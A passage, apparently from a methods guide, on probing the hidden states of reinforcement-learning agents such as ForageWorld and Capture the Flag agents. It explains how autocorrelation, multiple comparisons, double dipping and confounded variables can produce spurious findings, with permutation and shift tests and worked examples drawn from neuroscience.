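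The researchers ran the same analysis on agents at several points in training, on an untrained agent with random weights, and on a simpler agent trained by self-play (against copies of itself). During training, facts about the agent's own base became decodable first, then facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later facts about tagging and the teammate. The architecture and the questions stayed the same, so they cannot explain this order. The agent's changing behaviour might, because an agent that rarely reaches the opponents' base gives the probe few examples of being there.

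The best-known result is for the state "both flags are stray", in which both flags lie dropped away from their bases. The probe's AUC was 91 per cent on the full agent and 70 per cent on the self-play agent. Jaderberg and colleagues present this as an example of how well the full agent encodes features related to the past. Both agents were trained, so comparing them does not measure what training added. The full agent also had two recurrent cores where the self-play agent had one, which gave the probe more activations to work with, and it was trained with a different reward and different opponents. The 21-point gap shows that a linear probe can decode this state better from the full agent, but not which of these differences is responsible.

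The link to memory is even weaker, because flag status appears on the screen and the current image may contain most of the answer. If the display distinguishes a dropped flag from one that a player is carrying, a good image classifier would score close to 100 per cent, and the agent's 91 per cent would mean that some of the information had been lost or become harder to decode. Showing memory would require a baseline fitted on the images.

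The time offsets do little to settle the matter because they reach at most 20 frames into the past or future. The game runs at 60 frames a second, so 20 frames is a third of a second (or 1.3 seconds, if a "frame" means one of the agent's steps). Whether a player holds a flag seldom changes in that time, so a probe for the flag's status 20 frames earlier or later can do well by reading its current status. A better test would use only cases where the status changed in between, because copying the current status would then give the wrong answer.

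### A probe that answers questions

Fitting 200 probes takes a lot of work, and each needs its own target. Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, replaced them with one decoder that takes a question in English as an extra input. Their agent explores an L-shaped room and receives a reward for reaching each object. Its input is first-person images of 96 by 72 pixels. In every episode, the room contains a new random selection of objects, drawn from 50 kinds and 10 colours. The decoder is a small recurrent network that starts from the agent's hidden state, processes a question such as "What is the color of the chair near the table?" and outputs a one-word answer.

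The decoder's training signal stops at the hidden state, so it adjusts only the decoder's weights and can't change what the agent stores. Ordinary training works backwards from each error and adjusts every weight that contributed to it, which here would include the agent's. An auxiliary loss uses a decoder in this way. The agent would then learn to store whatever was needed to answer the questions, and good answers would reflect that extra training rather than what the agent had picked up by exploring.

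Das and colleagues score the answer at the last step of the episode, after 30 seconds of exploring. By then the chair and the table may be out of view, so a correct answer will often depend on memory. They also test combinations of object and colour that were absent from the decoder's training data, which makes it harder for the decoder to succeed by memorising questions. They compare agents trained only to explore with agents that also learned to predict their future observations, and conclude that the predictive agents encode facts about objects, quantities and spatial relations.

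Because this decoder is flexible, it may compute an answer that the agent never computed. To answer "Are there the same number of tables as chairs?", the decoder could extract a list of objects from the hidden state and count them. A correct answer therefore shows that the hidden state contains enough information to answer the question, but not that the agent has counted anything. The decoder also needs to be compared with a baseline that receives only the question, because some answers are more common than others and even a random guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

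### Past and future position in ForageWorld

The baseline ForageWorld agent has an auxiliary loss for position with the signal left on. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a separate ridge regression for each time offset from the present step to predict the agent's past or future position. The probes beat chance for offsets of up to 50 to 100 steps in both directions, and they improved during training. The researchers interpret the results for past positions as memory and those for future positions as planning.

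When they trained agents without the auxiliary loss, decoding fell to chance. They conclude that the reward objective alone did not lead the network to encode position. They used only a linear probe, so the network could still have encoded position in a form the probe could not read. But the result does rule out one strong reading of the main finding, that foraging for reward is enough to produce a linearly decodable representation of position. Removing the loss had little visible effect on how the agents moved, so a change in behaviour is unlikely to explain the difference, although performance did drop in large arenas.

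Allchin's experiments with automata suggest that how much a state-prediction loss raises probe scores depends on the task. In one group of tasks, the agent must track the remainder when a growing binary number is divided by $k$. Probe scores were measured as the improvement over a constant answer. When $k$ was 3, agents trained only on reward scored 99 per cent as high as agents that also learned to predict the state, but this fell to 31 per cent when $k$ was 11. Tracking position in an arena of 96 by 96 squares is presumably closer in difficulty to the harder tasks.

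In ForageWorld, Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained each probe on the first 75 per cent of every episode and tested it on the last 25 per cent. This split was meant to keep the probe from matching test steps to neighbouring training steps, and it mostly does. But the test steps come from the same arenas as the training steps, and late in an episode the agent revisits places it explored earlier. The probe could learn to link a view of a particular lake to a position, then use that link when the agent returns. They varied the number of arenas and found that a single probe worked for many of them at once, which limits how much it could have memorised about each. Only a test on arenas left out of training would show whether the probe relies on such memorisation.

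The split may also have made the test harder, since agents start at the centre, explore outwards and behave differently later on. It also causes a small leak at the boundary, because with an offset of 100 steps into the future, the last 100 training steps have labels from the test period. Holding out whole episodes would fix both the leak and the problem of familiar arenas, and the researcher could still report the late part of each test episode separately.

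### Does decoding the future show planning?

An agent's current position helps a great deal in predicting where it will be in 50 steps. ForageWorld agents move through neighbouring squares and spend about 26 per cent of their steps asleep, unable to move. An agent that has just fallen asleep may well be on the same square 50 steps later. The auxiliary loss trained the network to encode the agent's current position, so a probe can predict future positions from that information alone.

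The study uses the agent's average displacement as its chance level. How strict this is depends on the decoding target, which the paper describes in two ways. The methods define it as the displacement between the present position and the past or future one, but the results refer to position relative to the origin. Even when the target is displacement, the present position still carries information about it, because an agent near the eastern edge of an arena can go only so far east and will probably return towards the middle.

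The size of this effect is easy to work out. Let $x_t$ be one coordinate, measured from its average, and suppose that its average and spread stay the same throughout the episode. Let $r$ be the correlation between $x_t$ and $x_{t+\Delta}$. The best linear prediction of the displacement $x_{t+\Delta} - x_t$ from the present position alone is $-(1-r)\,x_t$, and it accounts for a share of the variation equal to

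$$R^2_{\text{displacement}} = \frac{1-r}{2}.$$

If the target is the future position, the share is $r^2$. With $r = 0.6$, a probe that reads only the present position would reduce the RMSE by about 11 per cent for displacement and 20 per cent for position, compared with a constant guess. The correlation between two steps is the same whichever comes first, so the results are the same for the past. An agent that accurately represents only its present position would therefore appear to have a plan and a memory of its route.

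This also fits the finding that removing the auxiliary loss eliminated decoding in both directions. It doesn't prove that present position was the only source, since an agent might need to know its position to plan at all.

Heading is another source. An agent that has moved east for the last ten steps is likely to continue east for a few more. The fair baseline is therefore a probe that receives the present position $p_t$ and a list of recent moves $m_t$, taken from the simulator's records. The hidden state's own contribution is the reduction in error when the probe receives it as well:

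$$\text{gain}(\Delta) = \mathrm{RMSE}(p_t, m_t) - \mathrm{RMSE}(p_t, m_t, h_t)$$

The baseline should be nonlinear, because the arena's edges have a nonlinear effect, and its inputs should include whether the agent is asleep, its four bodily levels and the current observation. A thirsty agent with a lake in view will probably walk to the lake, and we can predict that without its hidden state. Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not report a comparison with such a baseline, so their results don't show how much information the hidden state holds about the future beyond what the agent's present situation already provides.

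A gain for past offsets but not for future ones would suggest that the agent remembers its route but does not plan. A gain one or two steps ahead would mean little, because the network computes the probabilities of its next action from the hidden state, so any trained agent should show it. A gain 50 steps ahead would be more interesting, but the probe might still be detecting a habit, such as always going back to the last lake visited.

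The most informative cases are places where the agent's routes divide. A researcher could collect steps where the agent has the same position relative to the start, the same heading, and similar bodily levels and view, but then goes to a lake on some occasions and a food patch on others. If a probe fitted on other episodes can predict the agent's direction from the hidden state well before the routes separate, the network holds information about the destination that these circumstances don't reveal. To find out whether that information guides the agent's choice, the researcher would have to change it and see whether the agent goes somewhere else.

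## Testing whether the relation is more than chance

Suppose the activation of one unit in the ForageWorld agent has a correlation of 0.15 with the distance to the nearest lake over an episode of 10,000 steps. If the steps were independent samples, the standard error of a correlation between unrelated series would be about $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.01, so the observed correlation would be 15 standard errors from zero. Its p-value, the chance of getting a correlation at least this large from unrelated series, would be almost zero.

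But the steps aren't independent. The agent moves at most one square at a time, so its distance to the lake barely changes between steps, and much of its hidden state carries over. If the unit's activation happens to be high while the agent is far from the lake, both will probably still be true ten steps later, and the ordinary calculation counts one coincidence ten times. Statisticians use the term autocorrelation for this similarity between a series and its recent past.

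### How many independent samples 10,000 steps contain

For unrelated series $u$ and $x$, the variance of their correlation over $N$ steps is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}\rho_u(k)\,\rho_x(k),$$

where $\rho_u(k)$ is the correlation of $u$ with itself $k$ steps later. Suppose this correlation shrinks by a constant factor at each step, $a$ for the unit and $b$ for the event variable. The sum is then $(1+ab)/(1-ab)$, and the $N$ steps are worth

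$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

independent samples. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.99, then $ab = 0.9801$, and 10,000 steps are worth about 100 samples. The standard error is 0.1, so a correlation of 0.15 is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. Unrelated series would produce one at least that large, in either direction, about 13 per cent of the time.

In an ordinary test at the 0.05 level, any correlation beyond ±0.0196 is significant. If the true standard error is 0.1, about 84 per cent of unrelated pairs exceed that threshold. A longer recording doesn't lower this percentage, even at a million steps, because the threshold shrinks as fast as the true standard error does.

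If either series has no autocorrelation, $ab$ is zero and every step counts as a full sample. A light that flashes independently at random at each step would therefore be a safe event variable, even for a very slow unit.

The formula is a useful guide, but it is risky as a test because it depends heavily on $a$ and $b$. If both are 0.999, the same 10,000 steps are equivalent to only 10 samples. Telling 0.99 from 0.999 takes a recording much longer than the fluctuations. If a drift lasts the whole episode, there is no constant factor to estimate.

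### Value neurons that may not have been

Neuroscientists have had this problem with brain recordings. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical 2021 study in which Guido Meijer found that 70 per cent of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices.

The same error may have affected the widely accepted finding that neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, represent action values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) re-examined this finding in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*. An action value is the reward an animal expects from a particular action, such as choosing the left-hand option. The animal learns it gradually, so it changes slowly over trials. Researchers typically estimated two action values from the animal's choices and rewards, then looked for neurons whose activity was significantly related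 to exactly one of them. Several prominent studies had reported that 10 to 40 per cent of striatal neurons met this criterion.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this procedure to simulated neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk, changing by a small random amount on each trial. These neurons had no connection with the task, so about 10 per cent should have passed by chance (two tests at 5 per cent each). They also paired real recordings with action values from unrelated, simulated experiments:

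| Source of the activity | Share wrongly classed as value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated random walks | 42% |
| Basal ganglia of rats | 43% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |

Doubling the length of the experiment did not reduce the false-positive rate. For random walks, the rate should rise with more trials, because the threshold for significance falls while the neuron keeps drifting.

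They compared each neuron's relation to the action values of its own session with its relation to those of other sessions. This reduced the share of random walks that passed the test to the expected 10 per cent. It also made the test less sensitive. It detected 29 per cent of simulated neurons that truly followed an action value, compared with 42 per cent for the standard test. In real recordings from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, the share of neurons classed as value neurons fell from 32 to 3.6 per cent. About 2 per cent would pass by chance at the significance level they used. They concluded that the case for value neurons in the striatum needed new experiments.

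Shin, Jang and colleagues replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021) by retesting recordings from their earlier studies. They first checked their methods on null data, pairing the animals' real behaviour with simulated neurons that were unrelated to it but had realistic autocorrelation. They set the threshold so that 5 per cent of these neurons should pass by chance. More than 10 per cent passed an ordinary t-test. About 5 per cent passed each of four other tests: session permutation and pseudo-sessions (both explained below), and two versions of phase randomisation, which splits a neuron's activity into waves of different frequencies and shifts the timing of each at random.

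When Shin and colleagues applied these methods to neurons recorded from rats, they found action-value signals in most of the brain areas they tested. Session permutation gave the lowest counts, but these were still above chance in several areas, including the striatum. This result is the most persuasive part of the reply because session permutation requires no assumption about the shape of a neuron's drift. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, since they used different recordings.

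Their check is less reassuring about phase randomisation, because a fluctuation in their simulated firing rates shrank to about a tenth of its size within ten trials, whereas the reward probabilities stayed the same for about 40 trials at a time. In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) simulated neurons that drifted over a whole session and found that several methods, including phase randomisation, gave false-positive rates of up to 100 per cent. A method that passes a check on null data is safe only for data that drift in a similar way. With a simulated agent, the researcher can run this check on real activations by pairing them with events from other episodes and counting how many units pass the test.

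### Four ways to build a null distribution

A null distribution is the range of scores that an analysis gives when activations and events are unrelated. To build one, a researcher computes the score $V$ for the real data, then makes $B$ surrogate datasets in which any relation between the two records is broken, and computes the score $V'_i$ for each. If high scores mean a strong relation, the p-value is

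$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : V'_i \ge V\}}{B+1}.$$

The score can be a correlation, an AUC or the accuracy of a probe, provided the researcher refits the probe for every surrogate. A poor choice of score can make the test miss a real relation, but it doesn't produce extra false positives. A poor choice of surrogate does, and the main options differ in what they preserve:

| Surrogate | What it preserves | What it assumes |
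|---|---|---|
| Shuffled time steps | How often each value occurs | Steps are independent |
| Circular shift | The order of steps, except at one join | No trend over the episode |
| Session permutation | Each complete series, including trends | Episodes are independent and run under the same conditions |
| Pseudo-sessions | The complete activations, and the rule that generates the events | The rule is known and ignores the agent's behaviour |

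Shuffling the time steps destroys the autocorrelation that caused the problem. In the lake example, the shuffled correlations would have a standard deviation of 0.01, so the correlation of 0.15 would again wrongly appear to be 15 standard errors from zero. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, a study of single neurons, reports that random shuffling failed to remove spurious correlations over long timescales.

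A circular shift moves the whole event series along by some number of steps and wraps the end round to the beginning, so each surrogate has nearly the same autocorrelation as the original. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* used this test on recordings from monkeys and extended it to several sessions by shifting each one by its own random amount. Very small shifts barely change the data, so some researchers leave them out. *Tablet-Camera Iris Landmarks and EEG/PPG-Derived Arousal Indices During Naturalistic Reading* excluded shifts of less than a minute, twice the length of its measurement windows. It also notes that a slow drift creates a sudden jump where the end meets the beginning, which it identifies as the method's main weakness.

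That jump can produce a false positive. Suppose a unit rises steadily through every episode, like a clock, and the agent's distance from its starting point also rises steadily. The correlation between the two is 1. If the researcher shifts one series by a fraction $s$ of the episode, the correlation becomes

$$r(s) = 1 - 6s(1-s),$$

which is 0.46 for a shift of 10 per cent and −0.5 for a shift of half the episode. The real alignment beats every shifted one, so the test gives the smallest p-value it can, although the unit may have nothing to do with distance. Trends of this kind are likely in ForageWorld, where the agent explores outwards from the centre.

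Harris recommends a linear shift instead, which has no join. The researcher compares the central part of the event series with the matching part of the activations, then with earlier and later parts of the same length. The test is valid if at least one of the two series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. With 19 shifts in each direction, a conservative version of the test counts the result as significant at 0.05 only if the relation is stronger at the real alignment than at all 38 shifted ones. In Harris's simulations, it gave false positives in under 3 per cent of cases and detected a real relation in 89 to 100 per cent. It could still fail for the clock unit, because neither series is stationary.

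### Session permutation

Harris defines a correlation between two time series as a relation that holds across repeats of the experiment, and not merely across time points within one session. Session permutation tests for this directly. For an agent, with episodes as sessions, the steps are:

1. Record several episodes from the same frozen agent and cut them to the same length.
2. Compute the score between each episode's activations and its own events, and add up the scores.
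3. Reassign the events among the episodes at random, so that the activations from episode 3 might go with the events from episode 8, and compute the total again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times and compare the real total with the results.

Every series stays intact, so the null distribution reflects the data's autocorrelation and trends. The clock unit now fails the test, as it should, because it correlates just as well with the distances from any other episode.

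Harris advises using at least five sessions. Five sessions can be paired in $5! = 120$ ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. Cutting episodes to the same length excludes those in which the agent died early, so the result applies only to the longer episodes.

Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, used this test to find which brain regions have activity that predicts a mouse's next choice. They give an example of how a t-test can mislead. If an electrode drifts so that a neuron seems more active early in a session, and the session happens to begin with a run of left choices, the t-test will link the neuron to choosing left. They instead fitted a probe to the activity of all the neurons in a region and permuted whole sessions. Before the signal to move, activity in only one region predicted the choice ($p <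 10^{-5}$).

Session permutation can also be too strict. In the experiments that Shin and colleagues reanalysed, the better option changed sides after about 40 trials in every session. Action values in one session therefore resembled those in another, or their mirror image, so even a neuron that truly encoded value correlated with action values from the wrong session. An agent that eats, sleeps and drinks on a regular schedule would cause the same problem. Varying the agent's starting levels of food and energy would help break up the schedule.

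The test also requires comparable episodes. If a researcher mixes episodes from early and late in training, both the activations and the behaviour will differ between the two groups, and matched pairs may score higher than shuffled ones for that reason alone. The researcher should therefore permute episodes only within one version of the agent.

### Pseudo-sessions

An experimenter who generates the event variable at random can generate new sequences for comparison instead of borrowing events from other sessions. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, recorded from 139 mice that had to report whether an image appeared on the left or the right. After 90 balanced trials, the image appeared on one side 80 per cent of the time in blocks of 20 to 100 trials, with the favoured side switching between blocks. For each session,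 the researchers typically generated 200 new sequences using the same rule and tried to decode each one from the recorded activity. The mouse had never seen those sequences, so any success came from slow drift or coincidence.

The mouse's choices don't follow a rule that the experimenter controls, so Meshulam and colleagues fitted a model of each mouse's decisions and used it to generate artificial choices. The resulting null distribution is only as good as the model. They had no adequate model for the speed of the wheel that the mouse turned to respond, so they used "imposter" sessions made from the wheel movements of other mice. The decoder predicted imposter speeds better than imposter velocities (which include direction), probably because speed follows much the same course on every trial. Without this comparison, part of the decoder's score for speed would have looked like information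 about the particular trial.

Most event variables in a foraging task depend on the agent's behaviour. Whether a cow is on screen depends on where the agent has walked, so a researcher can't redraw that variable and keep the old activations. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) describes exact tests for experiments in which the stimuli depend on the subject's earlier actions. The researcher can redraw the random events conditional on what has already happened.

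A simulator makes this practical because it contains the probability of every random event. Suppose that searching a bush yields food with a probability $p_t$ that depends on the terrain, and let $x_t$ be 1 if food appears and 0 if it doesn't. If $h_t$ is the activation of a unit immediately afterwards, one possible statistic is

$$Z = \frac{\sum_t (x_t-p_t)\,h_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t-p_t)^2\,h_t^2}},$$

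where the sums cover every search. If food has no immediate effect on the unit, each term in the upper sum averages zero whatever happened before, and $Z$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution over many searches. Autocorrelation in the unit does no harm, because the surprises $x_t - p_t$ are uncorrelated with each other. Harris (2022), in *The martingale Z-test*, develops a test on this principle and notes that rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence of an immediate causal effect.

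### As many matched episodes as needed

Animal experiments rarely provide enough sessions, or sessions that are similar enough. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* warns that ten trials allow at most 100 pairings of a response with a stimulus, so 1,000 random draws must repeat some of them. Harris notes that activity and behaviour can appear related only because the animal tires and the recording deteriorates over consecutive sessions.

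A simulator largely removes these limits. Episodes are independent and run under identical conditions if the weights are frozen, the hidden state starts from zero, and each episode has a new random seed. A researcher can also test a single unusual episode by comparing its activations with its own events and with events from 999 new episodes.

In the lake example, one episode gave a correlation of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.1. If the average over 25 such episodes is also 0.15, the standard error is $0.1/\sqrt{25} = 0.02$, and the result is 7.5 standard errors from zero. That figure is trustworthy because the 25 episodes really are independent. (If the two series share a trend in every episode, the comparison should be with the average for mismatched episodes and not with zero.)

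The researcher also has to decide what "matched" means. If all episodes use the same arena and the agent usually follows the same route, mismatched episodes will show similar positions at similar times. The test will then detect only what differs between runs, not anything that comes from the usual route. If each episode uses a new arena, routes differ more, and a unit that tracks the agent's progress along its route is more likely to pass.

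### Thousands of tests at once

If a researcher tests 30 of the logged ForageWorld variables against all 512 recurrent units, that makes 15,360 tests. Even if every p-value is correct and no unit is related to any of these variables, about 768 pairs will have a p-value below 0.05.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here it becomes

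$$\frac{0.05}{15{,}360} \approx 3.3\times10^{-6}.$$

With 1,000 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. This is above the threshold, so no pair could pass, however strong its relation. Reaching the threshold would take more than 307,000 permutations.

The maximum-statistic test needs far fewer permutations. For each one, the researcher reassigns the events in the same way for every unit and variable, computes all 15,360 scores, and keeps only the largest absolute value. A real score is significant after correction if its absolute value exceeds 95 per cent of the maxima from 1,000 permutations. The chance of even one false positive among all the pairs is then about 5 per cent.

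Slow variables have wider null distributions than fast ones, so they would produce most of the maxima and set a needlessly high threshold for the rest. To prevent this, the researcher can first convert each score into standard deviations from its own null average. If the 15,360 tests were independent and the scores normal, the threshold would be about 4.65 standard deviations. For an average over 25 episodes with a standard error of 0.02, that is a correlation of about 0.093, so the lake unit at 0.15 would exceed it. In practice, many units vary together, which makes the maxima smaller and lowers the threshold. The Bonferroni correction does not adjust for this.

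Avoiding every false positive may be too strict for a first search. An alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{m}.$$

The researcher then reports the first $k$ pairs. Suppose the acceptable share of false findings, $q$, is 0.05 and the thousandth-smallest p-value is just under 0.0033. About 50 of 15,360 p-values would fall below that by chance alone, so about 50 of the 1,000 reported pairs are likely to be false.

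Meshulam and colleagues used this procedure with $q = 0.01$ across 201 brain regions because they expected the tests to be largely independent. Tests on units in one recurrent network are less likely to be independent. The procedure still works under some kinds of positive dependence, but false findings then tend to occur together, with none in most analyses and hundreds in a few. It also needs fine-grained p-values. With 999 permutations and $q = 0.05$, no pair can count as significant unless at least 308 pairs score higher on the real data than on every permutation.

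The number of tests includes those that the researcher tried but didn't report. If the search also covered 21 time lags, there were 322,560 tests. The maximum-statistic test can include the lags by taking the maximum over them too.

### Confirming a finding on new episodes

Choosing the best unit also inflates its score. If correlations measured in a single episode have a standard error of 0.1, the strongest correlation among 512 independent, unrelated units would typically be about 0.32. On a new episode, the same unit's expected correlation would be zero. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call using the same data for selection and analysis "double dipping" and warn that it distorts the results.

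Researchers can avoid this by dividing the episodes into an exploratory set and a confirmatory set. On the exploratory set, they can freely try different lags, remove outliers and invent new event variables. Before looking at the confirmatory set, they write down the unit or probe, the event variable, the lag, the direction of the effect, the score and the test. They then run that test once. If they carry five hypotheses forward, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01, and 1,000 permutations are more than enough to produce p-values that low.

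With a simulator, the researcher can write down the hypothesis first and then generate the confirmatory episodes from new seeds, so nobody can have looked at them beforehand. If the test fails and the researcher revises the hypothesis in response, those episodes become exploratory, and the revised hypothesis needs a new set.

The researcher also fixes a probe's weights and penalty before the confirmatory run, then tests the probe on new episodes rather than on a held-out part of a single episode. Cross-validation within a session produced false positives in Harris's simulations, because a slow drift can continue from the training part into the test part.

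New episodes protect against chance, but if a third variable causes the correlation, it will cause it again in the new episodes.

### When the sample is the agent

What counts as an independent sample depends on the claim. If the claim is "unit 47 in this network follows the distance to the lake", each episode is an independent sample. If the claim is "agents trained this way learn to track the distance to the lake", each separately trained agent is one sample, however many episodes it provides, because each training run begins with different random weights and may find a different solution.

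Lebedeva and colleagues followed the same logic when they silenced part of the cortex and measured how well the mice chose. They had 44,243 trials from 82 sessions for one region, but these came from six mice. Their main test compared each mouse with itself, so the sample size was six.

If $A$ agents each run $E$ episodes, the standard error of the average score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2}{A} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{AE}},$$

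where $\sigma_A$ is the spread of true scores between agents and $\sigma_E$ is the spread between episodes of one agent. Suppose both are 0.1. Five agents with 1,000 episodes each give a standard error of 0.045, and more episodes would hardly reduce it. Twenty agents with only 10 episodes each give 0.023, although the total falls from 5,000 episodes to 200. Training another agent usually costs far more than running another episode, which makes it tempting to add episodes instead.

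Unit 47 in one agent has no special connection with unit 47 in another, so researchers can't average the scores of units with the same number. They can compare a score for the whole layer, such as a probe's accuracy on new episodes. They can also repeat the entire search in each agent, choosing the best unit on exploratory episodes and scoring it on confirmatory ones. With very few agents, showing every agent's score is better than relying on a statistical test.

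### Once everything is significant

With 10,000 episodes, the standard error in the lake example falls to 0.001. A correlation of 0.005 is then five standard errors from zero, although it accounts for only 0.0025 per cent of the unit's variance. A recurrent network mixes all its inputs, so few correlations between units and events are likely to be exactly zero. A researcher with a fast simulator could therefore make almost every correlation in the search statistically significant by running more episodes.

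The size of the effect then matters more than the p-value. Meshulam and colleagues subtracted the median score of the null distribution from the decoding score, so that drift and stereotyped behaviour don't count towards the effect. They note that a region can have a significant p-value but a negative effect, because a few strong sessions can outweigh many weak ones in the combined test while the median session stays below chance.

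Another option is to require a minimum effect size as well as significance. Hallinen, Dempsey and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding locomotion from population neural activity in moving C. elegans*, looked for neurons that followed a worm's speed or body bending. In their main example recording, a neuron had to pass a corrected significance threshold of $1.9\times10^{-4}$ against shuffled data that kept its correlation structure. It also needed a correlation of at least 0.4 in either direction, a cutoff that is a matter of judgement.

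For a single unit, a researcher could base the minimum effect size on how well the unit would work as a detector, for example by requiring an AUC of 0.8. For a probe, the relevant effect size is its improvement over the observation baseline. The researcher should choose the minimum before running the confirmatory episodes and report the effect with a confidence interval. If a probe's AUC is 0.02 above the baseline and the interval for that improvement runs from 0.018 to 0.022, the researcher can be confident that the improvement is real but small.

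## Separating variables that occur together

When a foraging agent has food in view, it will probably get a reward soon, and it is probably walking towards the food and in one of the places where food appears. A unit that follows any one of these variables will usually correlate with the others too. The tests in the previous section can establish that a relation is real, but not which variable the unit follows.

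Suppose that a unit's activation $u$ follows expected reward $v$ with a correlation of 0.6, and that the rest of its variation has nothing to do with food. Suppose also that expected reward has a correlation of 0.8 with food in view, $f$. The unit's correlation with food is then

$$\rho_{uf} = \rho_{uv}\,\rho_{vf} = 0.6\times0.8 = 0.48.$$

With a standard error of 0.02, that is 24 standard errors from zero. A researcher who logged food in view but not expected reward would report that the unit represents food.

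### Statistical controls

If the log includes both variables, the researcher can compute a partial correlation. This takes the part of $u$ and the part of $f$ that a linear function of $v$ can predict, removes both, and correlates what remains:

$$\rho_{uf\cdot v} = \frac{\rho_{uf}-\rho_{uv}\,\rho_{vf}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{uv}^2)(1-\rho_{vf}^2)}}$$

In the example, the numerator is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, so the unit has no relation to food beyond what expected reward explains. The reverse calculation, which controls for food, gives a partial correlation of 0.41 with expected reward. Together, these results suggest that the unit represents expected reward rather than food.

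Regression separates several variables at once. The researcher fits $u$ as a weighted sum of variables such as expected reward, food in view, position and recent movement. In the example, with every variable scaled to a standard deviation of 1, expected reward gets a weight of 0.6 and food in view gets a weight of zero.

Both methods assume linear relations. If the unit responds only when expected reward is very high, a linear fit will miss part of that response and may attribute it to food in view. Matched samples avoid this assumption. The researcher pairs each step that has food in view with one that doesn't but has nearly the same expected reward and location, then averages the differences in activation. For a unit that follows only expected reward, the average should be close to zero.

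The matched steps may be unusual, though. In ForageWorld, if a cow is in view but the expected reward is low, a predator may be nearby. The test would then compare steps that have both a cow and a predator with steps that have neither, and a unit that responds to predators could be mistaken for one that responds to food.

Researchers can also control for too much. The network computes its next action from the hidden state, so a unit's activation may cause the agent to approach. If a food unit makes the agent approach, looking only at steps where it approaches discards most of the steps where the unit was inactive, and the unit's real relation to food may disappear. Controlling for movements made before the current step doesn't cause this problem.

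### When two variables hardly ever separate

A regression can separate two variables only by using the steps on which they differ. If their correlation is $r$, estimating either one's contribution as precisely as if they were uncorrelated takes about $1/(1-r^2)$ times as many samples. For $r = 0.8$, that is 2.8 times as many, which a simulator can easily generate.

The Atari game Pong is a much harder case, because the computer-controlled enemy paddle moves up and down with the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the enemy paddle and the ball, from 100,000 frames of random play sampled every tenth frame, which makes the factor about 125. *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) reports a correlation of only 0.84 over ten random games, a factor of 3.4, so the correlation is best measured in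 the recordings that the analysis will use. The few steps on which the two heights differ may also come from one kind of moment, such as the restart after a point.

Rare combinations are less of a problem than missing ones. In Allchin's automaton tasks, the agents' own play reached at least 93 per cent of the states on average, though their habits made some of these rare. Giving rare steps more weight can partly correct for this. If a combination never occurs, weighting cannot help, and a regression's predictions for it depend entirely on its formula.

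### When the control variable is noisy

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature correctly reduced it to −0.02. They then controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, in which only 40 per cent of the variance reflected the actual temperature. The partial correlation was 0.33 and highly significant. This spurious result appeared in 92 per cent of 10,000 repetitions.

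More data make false positives more likely, because a test on a large sample can detect even the small part of the confounding that the control missed. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 30,000 observations, correlations of only 0.2 and measures that are 80 per cent reliable, a test at the 5 per cent level gives false positives 25 per cent of the time. Simulator recordings often contain far more than 30,000 observations.

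The simulator records variables such as food in view without error, but it does not store expected reward. A researcher might instead use the actual return, which equals the expected return plus luck. If luck makes up half of the actual return's variance, the unit in the example has a partial correlation of 0.32 with food and 0.21 with the return. Food then wrongly looks like the better explanation because it is recorded exactly.

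The researcher can reduce this noise by running the agent forward 20 times from one saved state of the world and the network, using a different random seed each time, and averaging the returns. This lowers the partial correlation with food to about 0.05. However, the average estimates the true expected return from that state, which may differ from anything the network computes.

### A two-by-two design

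The researcher can avoid most of these difficulties by building scenes in which the two variables are independent. Suppose the agent's training world contains food and coins of equal worth. A green light means that both pay out, and a red light means that neither does. Each test scene contains either food or a coin, under either light. Three explanations of the same unit then make different predictions:

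| Scene | Unit follows food | Unit follows expected reward | Unit follows rewarding food only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, green light | High | High | High |
| Food, red light | High | Low | Low |
| Coin, green light | Low | High | Low |
| Coin, red light | Low | Low | Low |

An ordinary recording may consist almost entirely of steps like those in the first and last rows, where all three explanations agree. With equal numbers of scenes in each row, food and expected reward have a correlation of zero. If $\bar u_{fr}$ is the average activation with food present ($f=1$) or absent ($f=0$) and reward available ($r=1$) or not ($r=0$), the effects are

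$$\text{food} = \tfrac12\left[(\bar u_{11}-\bar u_{01})+(\bar u_{10}-\bar u_{00})\right]$$

$$\text{reward} = \tfrac12\left[(\bar u_{11}-\bar u_{10})+(\bar u_{01}-\bar u_{00})\right]$$

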